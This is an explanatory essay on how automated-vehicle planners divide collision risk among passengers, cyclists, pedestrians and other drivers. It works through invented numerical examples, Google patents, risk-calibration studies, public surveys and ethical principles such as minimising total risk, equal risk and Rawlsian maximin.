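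Geisslinger and colleagues treat collisions with different road users as independent, which can also mislead. Suppose the cyclist swerves once in 1,000 passes and the lorry drifts once in 1,000. When both happen at once, the car between them has nowhere to go. If the two are unrelated, this happens once in a million passes. But if half of the cyclist's swerves come from gusts that also make the lorry drift, it happens once in 2,000.

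### The bus on the bridge

Goodall writes the sum for a whole trajectory as

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

where X is the trajectory, each x is a possible outcome, s(x) is its severity and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that trajectory. The lowest total is the safest choice.

He offers the sum for the case in which a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge, but gives no numbers. The numbers here are invented, on a scale where one death counts as 100. Driving off the bridge does 80 units of harm to the car's only occupant. Hitting the bus head-on does 40 to the occupant and 2 to each person on the bus. If the car tries to squeeze past, there is a 10% chance that the bus swings back in time and no one is harmed. Otherwise, the attempt does 70 to the occupant and 3 to each person on the bus, since a collision that catches only the corner of a car tends to injure people more than a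 full frontal one.

| Option | Only the driver on the bus | 30 people on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 80 | 80 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 40 + 2 = 42 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Try to squeeze past | 0.9 × (70 + 3) = 66 | 0.9 × (70 + 90) = 144 |

If only the driver is on the bus, the car should hit it head-on. Squeezing past would be better only if the chance of the bus swinging back were above about 42%, so a modest error in that probability would not change the choice. But if more than 20 people are on the bus, the calculation favours driving off the bridge, even though each of them faces only a minor injury.

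Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest morally. A better sensor might count the people on the bus, but whether many small injuries should together outweigh one severe injury depends on the principle for dividing risk.

### Changing lanes to see a traffic light

A Google patent applies the same arithmetic to an ordinary manoeuvre. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a car waiting behind a large lorry that hides a traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but create some new risks. Each penalty is a magnitude multiplied by a probability:

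| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
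| **Total before the right-turn item** | | | **8** |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100. The car has a 60% chance of reading it correctly from behind the lorry and a 90% chance from the left lane, so changing lanes gains 30. Subtracting the risk cost of 8 leaves 22, which is above the patent's example threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right at the light, the risk cost rises to 58 and the car stays in its lane.

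Hitting the pedestrian has by far the largest magnitude but adds only 1 to the total, the same as losing the camera's view. Giving it the same magnitude as hitting an oncoming vehicle would lower its penalty to 0.2 and leave the decision unchanged. The car would stay behind the lorry only if the penalty for hitting the pedestrian reached 13, which would require a magnitude of 1.3 million instead of 100,000.

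Goodall notes that the patent's magnitudes are only examples. They would be poor guides for a real car, because they treat hitting a pedestrian as only as bad as missing 2,000 turns, or 167 hours of delay if each missed turn delays a passenger by five minutes. At the official American prices used earlier for slowing down, one death is worth about 680,000 hours of delay. Even if only one such collision in ten were fatal, the pedestrian's magnitude should be about 400 times higher relative to the missed turn's. Her penalty would then be about 400, and the car would stay where it is.

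The total also depends on the starting point. A car waiting behind the lorry can also be hit from behind, and if that is equally likely in both lanes, the penalty of 3 is no reason to stay. Teller and Lombrozo allow counting either all the risk in the new position or only the difference from the old one. Both methods give each event a single magnitude, without separating harm to the car's passenger from harm to anyone else.

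### Where the estimates fail

Small probabilities like the pedestrian's 0.001% are hard to check, because a car would hit her on average only once in 100,000 lane changes. If the true figure were 0.013%, her penalty would be 13 and the car should stay behind the lorry, but 1,000 safe lane changes would not reveal the mistake. Random sampling has the same weakness. If the true probability is 0.001%, a planner that samples 1,000 positions will find no collision 99% of the time and estimate the risk as zero.

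Risk estimates that are large enough to check are often wrong. A set of estimates is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In the *CoSel* simulations with roadside sensors, trajectories with a predicted risk of 35% led to contact only 24% of the time, while vehicles on some trajectories rated at zero also hit people. The planner overestimated risk in the middle of the range and underestimated it at the bottom, where nearly all ordinary driving falls.

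Part of the trouble comes from how engineers train the predictors. Many predictors give an oval area that should contain a pedestrian's future position with a stated probability. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, explain that the usual training method can make these areas much too small or too large. They replaced its error measure with one that penalises both errors in the predicted position and any gap between an area's stated probability and how often pedestrians end up inside it. This made several existing predictors more reliable on recordings of real pedestrians.

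Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) tested how miscalibration affects a small simulated robot in a crowded corridor (*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*). When the robot's software was overconfident about both the pedestrians' movements and the robot's own position, it predicted an average collision risk of 0.09%, but the robot was too close to someone in 4.8% of time steps, more than 50 times the predicted rate.

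Making the software less confident about everything also failed. When the researchers inflated only its uncertainty about the pedestrians, the robot moved slowly but reached its goal in 95% of runs. When they also inflated its uncertainty about its own position, the average predicted risk halved, from 1.59% to 0.76%, and the robot sped up and succeeded in only 67% of runs.

Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. If a pedestrian must be somewhere in a strip two metres wide and the robot will cover one metre of it, the chance of a collision is 50%. If the software's estimate widens the strip to 20 metres, the chance falls to 5%, although she has not moved. The kind of uncertainty that makes one planner freeze can therefore lead another to take too much risk.

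Crash records have other biases besides the missing minor collisions that Tefft had to correct for. Front passenger seats are often empty, so impacts on that side injure fewer people in the data. A planner that used this pattern might steer impacts towards the passenger's side even when someone is sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues reduced this bias by treating impacts on either side of the car as equally dangerous.

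Records of ordinary driving have the opposite problem, because they contain almost no crashes. *VZCrash* (2026) collected 735,000 harsh-driving events from about 123,000 vehicles over two days and confirmed 143 crashes. If a detector caught three-quarters of those crashes and raised a false alarm on 1% of the other events, about 98.6% of its alarms would be false. The true number of crashes may be higher than 143, because *VZCrash* checked only the 1,000 events that its models had scored highest and would have missed any crash that scored lower.

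The dangerous moments that do appear in driving logs nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines how this affects models that generate video of what will happen next. The researchers gave two leading models footage from 100 real accidents, starting between two seconds and half a second before impact. The models often generated video with no collision, so a planner using them could rate a dangerous trajectory as highly as a cautious one.

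The Wisconsin team trained a new model on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos. It predicted imminent collisions better, with fairly few false alarms. But about 40% of the clips collected for training showed crashes, a far higher share than in real driving. Its predictions would therefore need calibrating before a planner could treat them as probabilities.

Crashes of a kind missing from the training data remain hard to predict. *BADAS* (2025) reports that a collision predictor trained on dashcam video caught fewer crashes of rare types absent from its training data. Such crashes are also hard to test, because nobody can safely stage them with real people. For its road test, the Wisconsin team instead moved a dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a slowly driven van.

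## Lane position, following distance and braking as ways of shifting risk

A car adjusts its position in the lane, its distance from the vehicle in front and its braking throughout every trip. Each adjustment can change the risk to several people, usually by amounts too small for them to notice.

### The lorry and the small car

Google's patent *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013) describes software that chooses where in its lane a car should drive. The software predicts when the car will be level with each nearby object and sets a sideways distance to keep from it. The distances imitate human driving. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists get more room because hitting them would do more harm. Lorries get more room than small cars because they "may tend to wobble".

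When the car cannot keep its preferred distance from everything around it, the software ranks those distances by priority. It can treat the distance to a pedestrian as a hard constraint, which the car may never break, and the distance to a guard rail or a small car as a soft constraint, which the car may break if necessary. When driving between a lorry and a small car, the car stays closer to the small car.

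In his 2016 paper, Goodall cites this manoeuvre as an example of risk transfer. He expects lorry drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars over millions of miles, although nobody agreed to the exchange. He presumes that the automated car moves because hitting the small car would be less severe than hitting the lorry. But the reason stated in the patent is the probability of a collision, since a wobbling lorry is more likely to drift into the automated car.

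An invented example shows who gains if the lorry really is the likelier to drift. Suppose that at any given gap, a collision with the lorry is four times as likely as one with the small car, and that each extra metre of room cuts the chance of a collision to a tenth. Moving 30 centimetres from the middle towards the small car then halves the chance of hitting the lorry, from 4 to 2 in ten million per pass, and doubles the chance of hitting the small car, from 1 to 2. On a scale where death counts as 100, let a collision with the lorry cost the automated car's passenger 20 and the lorry driver 1, and a collision with the small car cost the passenger 8 and the small car's driver 12. The risks, in ten-millionths, are:

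| Position of the automated car | Its passenger | Lorry driver | Small car's driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 88 | 4 | 12 | 104 |
| 30 cm nearer the small car | 56 | 2 | 24 | 82 |

The lorry driver has half as many crashes but gains little, because a collision with a car seldom hurts him. Goodall's description is right about crashes, but in terms of harm, nearly all the benefit goes to the automated car's passenger, while the small car's driver bears twice the risk.

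The move also lowers the total number of collisions, so software designed only to avoid collisions would make it too. Goodall thinks the public might accept such behaviour if companies were open about it and could justify it. A company could point to the lower total, but it would also have to explain why the car did not slow down and let the lorry go ahead. Slowing down would delay the passenger by a few seconds, but it would reduce the passenger's risk without adding to the small car's.

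### Room in front and room behind

Unlike moving sideways within a lane, leaving more room behind one vehicle does not reduce the room beside another. Goodall's example of a car that leaves longer gaps behind heavy vehicles is therefore not quite a risk transfer. The car's risk of hitting a lorry falls, while its risk of hitting a small car stays the same. Small cars make up a larger share of the remaining crashes, but their drivers are no worse off.

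They would complain that the designers could have protected them too. A longer gap causes some delay and tempts other drivers to cut in. If the designers accept those drawbacks behind a lorry but not behind a small car, they are deciding whose collisions are worth preventing. A loaded lorry needs far more room to stop than a car does, so a car behind a braking lorry has more time than it would have behind another car, and stopping distances therefore do not explain the difference. The better reasons for a longer gap are that the lorry blocks the view ahead and that running into it would hurt the car's passenger badly, and the second reason is again self-protection.

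A lorry's long stopping distance is a much greater danger when the lorry is behind the car. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) mentions a car that could brake hard for a deer while a lorry follows. The deer may move out of the way, and the lorry driver may not notice the braking in time.

As a rough example, suppose a car and the lorry behind it are both travelling at 100 km/h. The lorry is two seconds (56 metres) behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. After the car starts braking, the lorry covers 42 metres before it begins to slow and another 111 while braking, 153 in all. To avoid a collision, the car must take at least 153 − 56 = 97 metres to stop. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops in 42 metres, and the lorry hits it at about 70 km/h.

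If the deer is 70 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop in time, but only by braking so hard that the lorry runs into it. If the car brakes gently enough for the lorry to avoid hitting it, it reaches the deer's position after about three seconds, still doing 58 km/h. The deer may well have gone by then. If not, the collision could injure the passenger, but probably less badly than being hit by a loaded lorry at 70 km/h would.

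Gentle braking looks much worse if the car would hit a pedestrian instead of the deer. By Hussain and colleagues' figures, an impact at 58 km/h would kill her about half the time. Hard braking would save her but expose the car's passenger to a collision with the lorry behind. If a motorcyclist were following instead of the lorry, he would suffer most of the harm from hard braking. A car following a rule such as "always brake as hard as possible" would ignore these differences, but the rule would still determine who was exposed to the risk.

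Leaving more room in front can often avoid the choice. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop in 42 metres, a gap of 61 metres, or 2.2 seconds, lets the automated car take its full 97 metres to stop without hitting it, so the lorry behind can stop too. The longer gap protects people ahead and behind, and delays the passenger only slightly. It does not help when a deer or a pedestrian enters the gap.

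### Taking a risk for a stranger

Goodall's paper on the duty to act also considers a car that can protect somebody by staying where it is. An automated car is waiting at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it. A distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could escape into the next lane, which is free, but the driver might then continue through the crossing and hit the pedestrian. Even if the driver braked, he would need about 40 feet (12 metres) to stop. If the automated car stays where it is, it absorbs much of the impact, and its passenger is far better protected than someone on foot.

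Moving aside looks like ordinary collision avoidance. A planner that protected only its own passenger would always do it, while one that minimised total harm would stay. Goodall objects that the second planner would stay even if the crash left the passenger paralysed, since paralysis is less bad than the pedestrian's death, and he thinks most people would find that unacceptable. The passenger did nothing wrong and may feel entitled to get out of the way.

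An empty automated car has no passenger to protect, which strengthens the case for staying in place. But the distracted driver behind it can also be hurt. In the Phoenix and Scottsdale crashes, the drivers who hit the stationary Waymo cars had the worst injuries. If a car stays in place to protect a pedestrian, the driver behind it could be in a serious crash, though one that he caused.

Goodall also considers the reverse case, in which the automated car starts in the next lane and could move into the distracted driver's path. The expected harm after the move is the same as if the car had been there all along. But the car would be deliberately moving into a collision it could have avoided by doing nothing, which is a greater demand to place on its passenger.

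American common law would not require a human driver to make either sacrifice. A bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, with exceptions such as parents, lifeguards and people who caused the danger. Many countries in Europe and Latin America penalise people who fail to help. These laws apply to people, not products, so they are at most a guide to how a car should behave.

One moral view Goodall discusses would require a rescue only if the rescuer's loss would be comparable to what the other person stands to lose. He suggests capping the passenger's risk somewhat below the pedestrian's, but notes that nobody has defined this limit precisely. Software would need a definite number. It should also take the passenger's risk into account. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a planner that considered only other people's risk produced the worst overall result because it put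 so much risk on the automated car.

Manufacturers have a reason to set the passenger's limit low, because owners may want a car that puts them first. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could build in more self-protection than the law allows without advertising it. Particular models might become known for it. Investigators would struggle to prove the extra protection from one crash, because the software is complex and the car could have had many reasons for changing lanes.

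### From one pass to a whole fleet

Bull bars are a precedent for judging a design by its effect on injuries across many vehicles. These rigid metal frames protect the front of a vehicle in collisions with large animals but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. European rules now require them to pass pedestrian safety tests, even though drivers who fit them are not choosing to hurt anybody and most bull bars never touch a pedestrian.

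*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) argues that driving software can shift risk between road users. In its example, a car beside a cycle lane is more likely to hit a cyclist if it drives closer to the lane, and more likely to hit oncoming traffic if it drives further away. No single trip involves a choice between two lives, but if enough cars repeat the manoeuvre, some crashes are practically certain, and the position the designers chose affects how many of the victims are cyclists. This is sometimes called a statistical trolley problem.

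The example of the lorry and the small car shows how slowly such a pattern would emerge. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, and passes between a lorry and a small car once every ten miles, it makes about 21 million such passes a year. Moving 30 centimetres towards the small car reduces collisions with lorries from about eight a year to four, and raises collisions with small cars from about two to four. Someone who drives a small car past these vehicles 500 times a year has an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision each year, which she could never detect from her own experience.

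The company might not detect it soon either. Even if it knew the original rate exactly, a standard statistical test would need four to five years of crash data to have a good chance of showing that collisions with small cars had doubled. If the software changed in the meantime, as it surely would, the count would have to start again. Examining the software's rules or testing them in simulation is much quicker, and regulators could use the same methods to look for excessive self-protection.

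Human drivers also favour some people over others when they position their cars, but their habits vary, and no one can change them all at once. An automated fleet uses the same positioning rule in every car, so a bad rule does more harm but is easier to correct, since one update can change it across the fleet.

Total collisions in the example meanwhile fall from about ten a year to eight, so a regulator who looked only at the total would approve. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that a positive risk balance, meaning less overall harm than human driving causes, is not enough to make an automated vehicle acceptably safe. They want developers to limit risk transfer onto vulnerable groups as well.

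### Surveys of crashes and of ordinary driving

Surveys can help show whether people would accept these shifts, though the best-known ones concern unavoidable crashes. In six online studies, Bonnefon and colleagues described a car that would kill a group of pedestrians, up to 100 in some versions, unless it swerved and killed whoever was inside. Participants were more likely to consider swerving the moral choice when it would save more pedestrians. They still thought so when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, though less strongly. They liked the idea of other people buying cars that would swerve, but wanted cars that would protect the occupants for themselves. This mismatch is the "social dilemma". Participants also disapproved of regulations that would require cars to sacrifice their occupants.

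Other crash surveys found less selfishness. Participants in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked people to program their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, though the perceived risk of injury affected their choice.

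Krügel and Uhl ran three American studies, with 1,011 participants in total, to test whether uncertainty changes these judgments. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley and kill one person to save five. Support was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping by themselves, and fell gradually to 49% as that chance rose to 80%. In the third study, an empty automated car had to pass either five road workers or one. With a 1% chance of an accident on either side, 90% would put the single worker at risk. Support again fell gradually as the risk to the five dropped to 0.2%.

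If participants counted only expected deaths, we would expect them to split evenly at the end, because five people with a 20% chance of dying amount to one expected death, the same as one person who is certain to die. The gradual decline is harder to explain by expected deaths alone. When the five have a 50% chance of escape, diverting the trolley still saves 1.5 lives on average, so everyone who counted only expected deaths would divert it. Some participants must have given the lower probability extra weight or been reluctant to divert the trolley at all.

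### The German survey

In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, participants could move the automated car between its two neighbours in 99 steps. Of 4,104 people from a representative sample, the researchers kept the 1,807 who answered two questions about the task correctly. Each person saw one of 29 situations, with the car at a random starting position. The situations differed in how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether a car or a cyclist was on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the automated car. Red bars showed how the chance of each collision changed as the car moved.

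When both neighbouring cars had one occupant, participants left the automated car almost exactly in the middle, where a collision was least likely. When the automated car was empty, they moved it about 2.3 steps away from a neighbouring car for each additional occupant in that car. With five occupants in one car and one in the other, the automated car was therefore roughly nine steps further from the fuller car than when the numbers were equal. Participants who imagined themselves inside the automated car moved it 2.0 steps per additional occupant, which was not significantly different from the 2.3 steps for an empty car.

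Habits may also have affected the answers. People moved the car about 3.6 steps less when the fuller vehicle was on the right, which Krügel and Uhl suspect reflects the German rule that traffic in a jam must leave a corridor for emergency vehicles between the left lane and the others. Age, sex and attitude to risk made no significant difference. Cyclists received a little extra room, but this effect was clear only when the car on the other side held four or five people. Cyclists' greater vulnerability cannot explain the extra room, because every collision in the survey was fatal to everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that it could be justified because cyclists endanger others less.

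Most participants who moved the car away from the middle probably knew that they were making a collision more likely. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back and asked 51 of them to put the car where an accident was least likely. Their average choice was step 49.5, almost exactly the middle. In a separate test, 50 of 57 picked the safer of two pictures. But more than half of the original sample had failed the control questions, and we cannot tell from the survey what those people would want once they understood the task.

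The nine steps are also hard to turn into a rule for a car. Participants saw bars rather than numbers, so their answers show which way they wanted the car to move more clearly than how much extra risk they would accept to spare a life.

### Eight countries

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), the larger study, gave the lane-position task to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. Preferences were strikingly similar, and the vast majority in every country moved away from the position with the fewest accidents to take severity into account. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries. Participants in none of them gave cyclists more room than their vulnerability warranted, so the small bonus for cyclists in the German survey may have been a quirk of that survey.

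The agreement contrasts with the results of the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected almost 40 million judgments about unavoidable crashes from 233 countries and territories. It found wide support for saving more people, but some preferences varied in strength. For example, people in an eastern group of countries favoured the young less strongly than people elsewhere. Krügel and Uhl infer that a worldwide agreement would be easier to reach on ordinary driving than on crashes. That is plausible, but the lane task also leaves out the most divisive questions. Participants cannot show a preference for the young, for instance, because they can only move a car left or right among people of unspecified age.

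The finding that the vast majority left the safest position also needs some care. When the 51 Germans tried to find that position, their answers had a standard deviation of about 12 steps, so many people will miss the middle even if they are aiming for it. The consistent shift towards the emptier car is stronger evidence, because random errors would cancel out.

In the lane task, people judge where a car should drive, not which car they would choose for themselves, so it is not a fair test of the social dilemma. A fair test would offer participants two cars that differ only in how they position themselves in traffic. People may also be more generous when the stakes are low. Krügel and Uhl compare this to being willing to enter a burning building to rescue a child if there is a reasonable chance of getting out alive.

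### What the experts said

Suryana and colleagues asked experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist, collecting reasons rather than votes. They invited 35 experts, and 18 agreed to an interview: seven from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. The interviews began with open questions about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, from moral principles to the details of steering and braking.

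The study rests on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act one way or another. In the cyclist case, these included the passenger's punctuality and comfort, the cyclist's safety, the traffic rules and public acceptance. The researchers propose, based on the answers, that a car may break a rule if strict obedience would undermine something more important, provided it can justify the exception.

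The experts put safety first, but that does not resolve conflicts between two people's safety. The cyclist case hardly tests such a conflict, because the opposite lane was empty and crossing the line gave the cyclist more room without endangering anyone in sight. If a car had been approaching, the experts would have had to say how much of the cyclist's risk its driver should take on. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) presented 46 experts with two sharper conflicts and changed the details to see which principles made them keep or abandon their first opinion. But both cases resembled trolley problems, so this study also leaves open how to divide risk in everyday driving.

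### What preferences can justify

The surveys are good evidence against treating collision avoidance as the whole task, as engineers often do. Most of Krügel and Uhl's participants wanted something else. A company that programmed its cars to minimize the chance of a collision, regardless of who was in the other vehicle, could not claim to be doing what the public asked for. Road users bear the risk, which is a reason to consult them.

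However, these results do not show that people approve of the manoeuvre in the Google patent. In the German survey, every crash killed everyone, and participants moved towards the vehicle with fewer occupants. The patent's car moves towards a small car because the lorry may wobble, and the two possible collisions would injure different people to different degrees. Participants did not have to decide whether to make a passenger safer at the expense of a more vulnerable road user nearby.

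Preferences can also rest on mistaken beliefs. In another American survey, with 1,138 participants, Krügel and Uhl found that most people believed automated vehicles could detect a collision, stop and call the police. Many vehicles cannot do so reliably, and there may be no rule requiring it. Yet this ability mattered enough to participants to change their views on which way the car should steer. More experience with automated cars could change other answers too.

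Krügel's dissertation summarises several philosophers' objections to relying on surveys at all. Nyholm points out that surveys collect people's choices without the arguments for them, which ethics needs. Lundgren warns that the preferences may be racist or otherwise bad. Goodall cites a survey in which respondents valued the lives of older pedestrians less. A car that used those values would violate the ban on age discrimination in the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body to which many of the car's designers might belong.

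Krügel and Uhl propose building a consensus by training an algorithm on the judgments of a representative sample. They draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that imposing a risk can be acceptable if consensus supports it. But an average of people's judgments is not a consensus, because if half the participants want the car on the left and half on the right, the average is the middle, which none of them chose.

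Goodall considers having cars copy the whole spread of opinion, which can be worse than always following the majority. In the road-worker example, the chance of an accident is 1% on either side. A car that matched the American answers would put the single worker at risk nine times in ten and the group of five once in ten. If each accident killed everyone on that side, the average would be 1.4 deaths per accident, compared with one if the car always followed the majority.

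Following the majority avoids that problem, but the single worker may not agree with the majority. If he asks why he should face a risk to spare five others, telling him that 90% of surveyed Americans preferred it is a weak answer. He deserves a reason he could accept even if he disagreed with them.

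## Principles for dividing risk among road users

The single road worker wants a reason that does not depend on how many people agree with it. Philosophers have proposed several principles that could supply one, and an invented example shows how they differ. An automated car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Its planner has found four trajectories, which differ in speed, timing and distance from the other two road users. The risks are in units of harm per million passes, on the scale where a death counts as 100:

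| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

A car that puts its passenger first chooses option A, one that equalises risk chooses B, one that minimises total risk chooses C, and one that keeps the highest individual risk as low as possible chooses D. People who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about which option the car should choose.

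### Least total risk

Over 100 million passes, option C causes harm equivalent to 9 deaths, D to 11.5, and B to 15. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why such totals are a good guide to often-repeated decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die, because chance variations largely cancel out over so many crashes.

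They do not cancel out in a single rare decision. Suppose someone must choose between a 0.1% chance of 50 deaths and a 10% chance of one death. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know which choice will lead to fewer actual deaths. A fleet applies the same overtaking rule millions of times, so its situation is closer to the seat belt case.

Hansson nevertheless thinks that a rational person may refuse to minimise the total. In his example, gas is leaking in a factory. The only competent repairman can stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas would spare him but give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending him in would result in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would result in ten, yet it may still be unfair to send him. A total leaves out who suffers each harm, so a large enough gain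 to other people can justify any loss to one person.

The cyclist can make a similar complaint about C, where she bears 6 of the 9 units. Compared with D, C lowers the passenger's and the oncoming driver's risk by 2 units each and raises hers by 1.5. But her complaint is much weaker than the repairman's, because his risk rises from almost nothing to a 90% chance of death, while hers rises by about one death in 67 million passes. She may also be the passenger on another day.

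### The helmeted motorcyclist

Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet, raises a different problem. Suppose a collision does 60 units of harm to a rider without a helmet and 40 to a rider with one. If a car must hit one of them, it does less harm by hitting the rider with the helmet. By the same rule, Goodall notes, a car that had to hit one of two other vehicles would hit the one with the better safety rating. In both cases the car hits the people who took more care over their safety, and because the software applies the rule every time, it consistently protects less careful people by endangering more careful ones.

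The problem arises even when a crash is avoidable. A car programmed to minimise total harm will drive slightly closer to the rider with the helmet when it passes between the two. Equalising risk has the same effect, because the riders' risks are equal only when the car is 50% more likely to hit the one with the helmet. Protecting the worst-off also favours the rider without a helmet. The problem therefore comes from counting people's own precautions when measuring their risk, regardless of how the planner uses that measurement.

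This would probably not give riders a reason to stop wearing helmets. With these figures, a rider would be safer without one only if the software made helmeted riders at least 50% more likely to crash overall, counting crashes with human drivers and crashes with no other vehicle. An increase that large is hardly plausible. The stronger objection is that this is unfair, because the rider took the trouble to protect herself and the software transfers part of that protection to somebody else.

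Designers could remove the unfairness to helmeted riders by having the planner treat all motorcyclists as equally well protected, though this would slightly increase total harm. They could not extend this to all road users, because a planner that assumed a cyclist was as well protected as a driver would pass far too close to her. But drivers pay for the protection of their cars just as riders pay for their helmets, so designers need a reason to count a car's protection and ignore a helmet's. One possible reason is that cars, unlike helmets, endanger other people.

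### Equal risk and levelling down

Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* proposes a principle of Fair Risk Distribution. It requires companies to program their vehicles so that everyone motor vehicles might harm bears as equal a share of the risk as possible, unless there is a morally compelling reason for an unequal division.

The principle is most attractive where wealth determines who rides in which kind of car. Berkey expects richer people to get automated cars first. He imagines that these cars have 70% fewer accidents than human-driven ones, and that when the two kinds collide, people in the human-driven car die five times as often. If the gap came mainly from software that prioritized the automated car's occupants, poorer people would bear extra risk because they could not afford the safer car. An expert interviewed for *Principles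 and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly wanted cars to treat road users equally regardless of their finances or social identity.

Taken literally, equality favours option B, even though everyone in the example is safer under D. Under D the passenger's risk is 4 instead of 5, the cyclist's is 4.5 and the oncoming driver's is 3. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, that equality can favour a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. A defender of equality can consistently reply that B is better than D in one respect, its equality, but worse overall. However, this reply relies on another value, such as reducing harm, to reject B.

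Berkey avoids levelling down by giving priority to reducing injuries and deaths. When a conflict is between people in different vehicles, his cars would therefore usually minimise total injuries and deaths. He can still call the result fair because he judges the distribution before anyone knows which conflicts they will face, and someone who might be in either vehicle benefits from the lower total. He concedes some exceptions, such as a person who regularly drives a particular road in only one direction. A more common exception would be a person who cycles everywhere and never rides in an automated car.

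Berkey suggests departing further from equality for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians endanger nobody just by walking, and cyclists endanger others only a little, while people who travel by car impose much larger risks for their own benefit. He finds it plausible that people in cars should therefore bear more of the risk. It might then be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several occupants. In the example, this reasoning counts in favour of D and against C, although C has the lower total.

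### Protecting the worst-off

Option D can also be defended without appealing to equality. The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules are those people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He thought they would follow the maximin rule, which selects the arrangement whose worst-off member does best. Equality and maximin rank B and D differently, because maximin accepts any inequality that leaves the worst-off person safer.

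In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a procedure for crashes. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben supports the approach by arguing that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, so engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology.

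Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it still hits them, and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Anyone the car spares has a 99% chance. The procedure then has three steps:

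1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action: 5% for braking and 1% for swerving.
2. Choose the action with the higher of these figures, which is braking.
3. If the figures tie, set them aside and compare the next lowest. If no difference ever appears, choose at random.

The car therefore brakes, although braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving would have led to about one. Leben replies that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. He also suggests that the result seems less strange to someone who really does not know which of the five people he will be.

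The second reply is hard to accept. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five has about a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves. A self-interested person would surely choose the swerve. To defend braking, Leben needs a reason for people behind the veil to ignore how likely they are to end up in each position.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling rejects the proposal using an axiom of standard rational choice theory. If someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one, they must be willing to accept some small enough chance of the bad outcome to get the good one instead of the middling one. Maximin does not allow this. With 1,000 pedestrians in the road instead of four, a person behind the veil would have only about one chance in 1,000 of being the passenger, but the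 car would still brake.

Keeling also doubts that Rawls's theory applies to crashes. Rawls was concerned with primary goods, which people need whatever else they want from life. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival is not obviously one.

The overtaking example shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose the planner finds a fifth trajectory with risks of 0.1 to the passenger, 4.6 to the cyclist and 0.1 to the oncoming driver. Its total risk is 4.8, compared with 11.5 for D, but maximin still selects D because the fifth trajectory would raise the cyclist's risk by 0.1.

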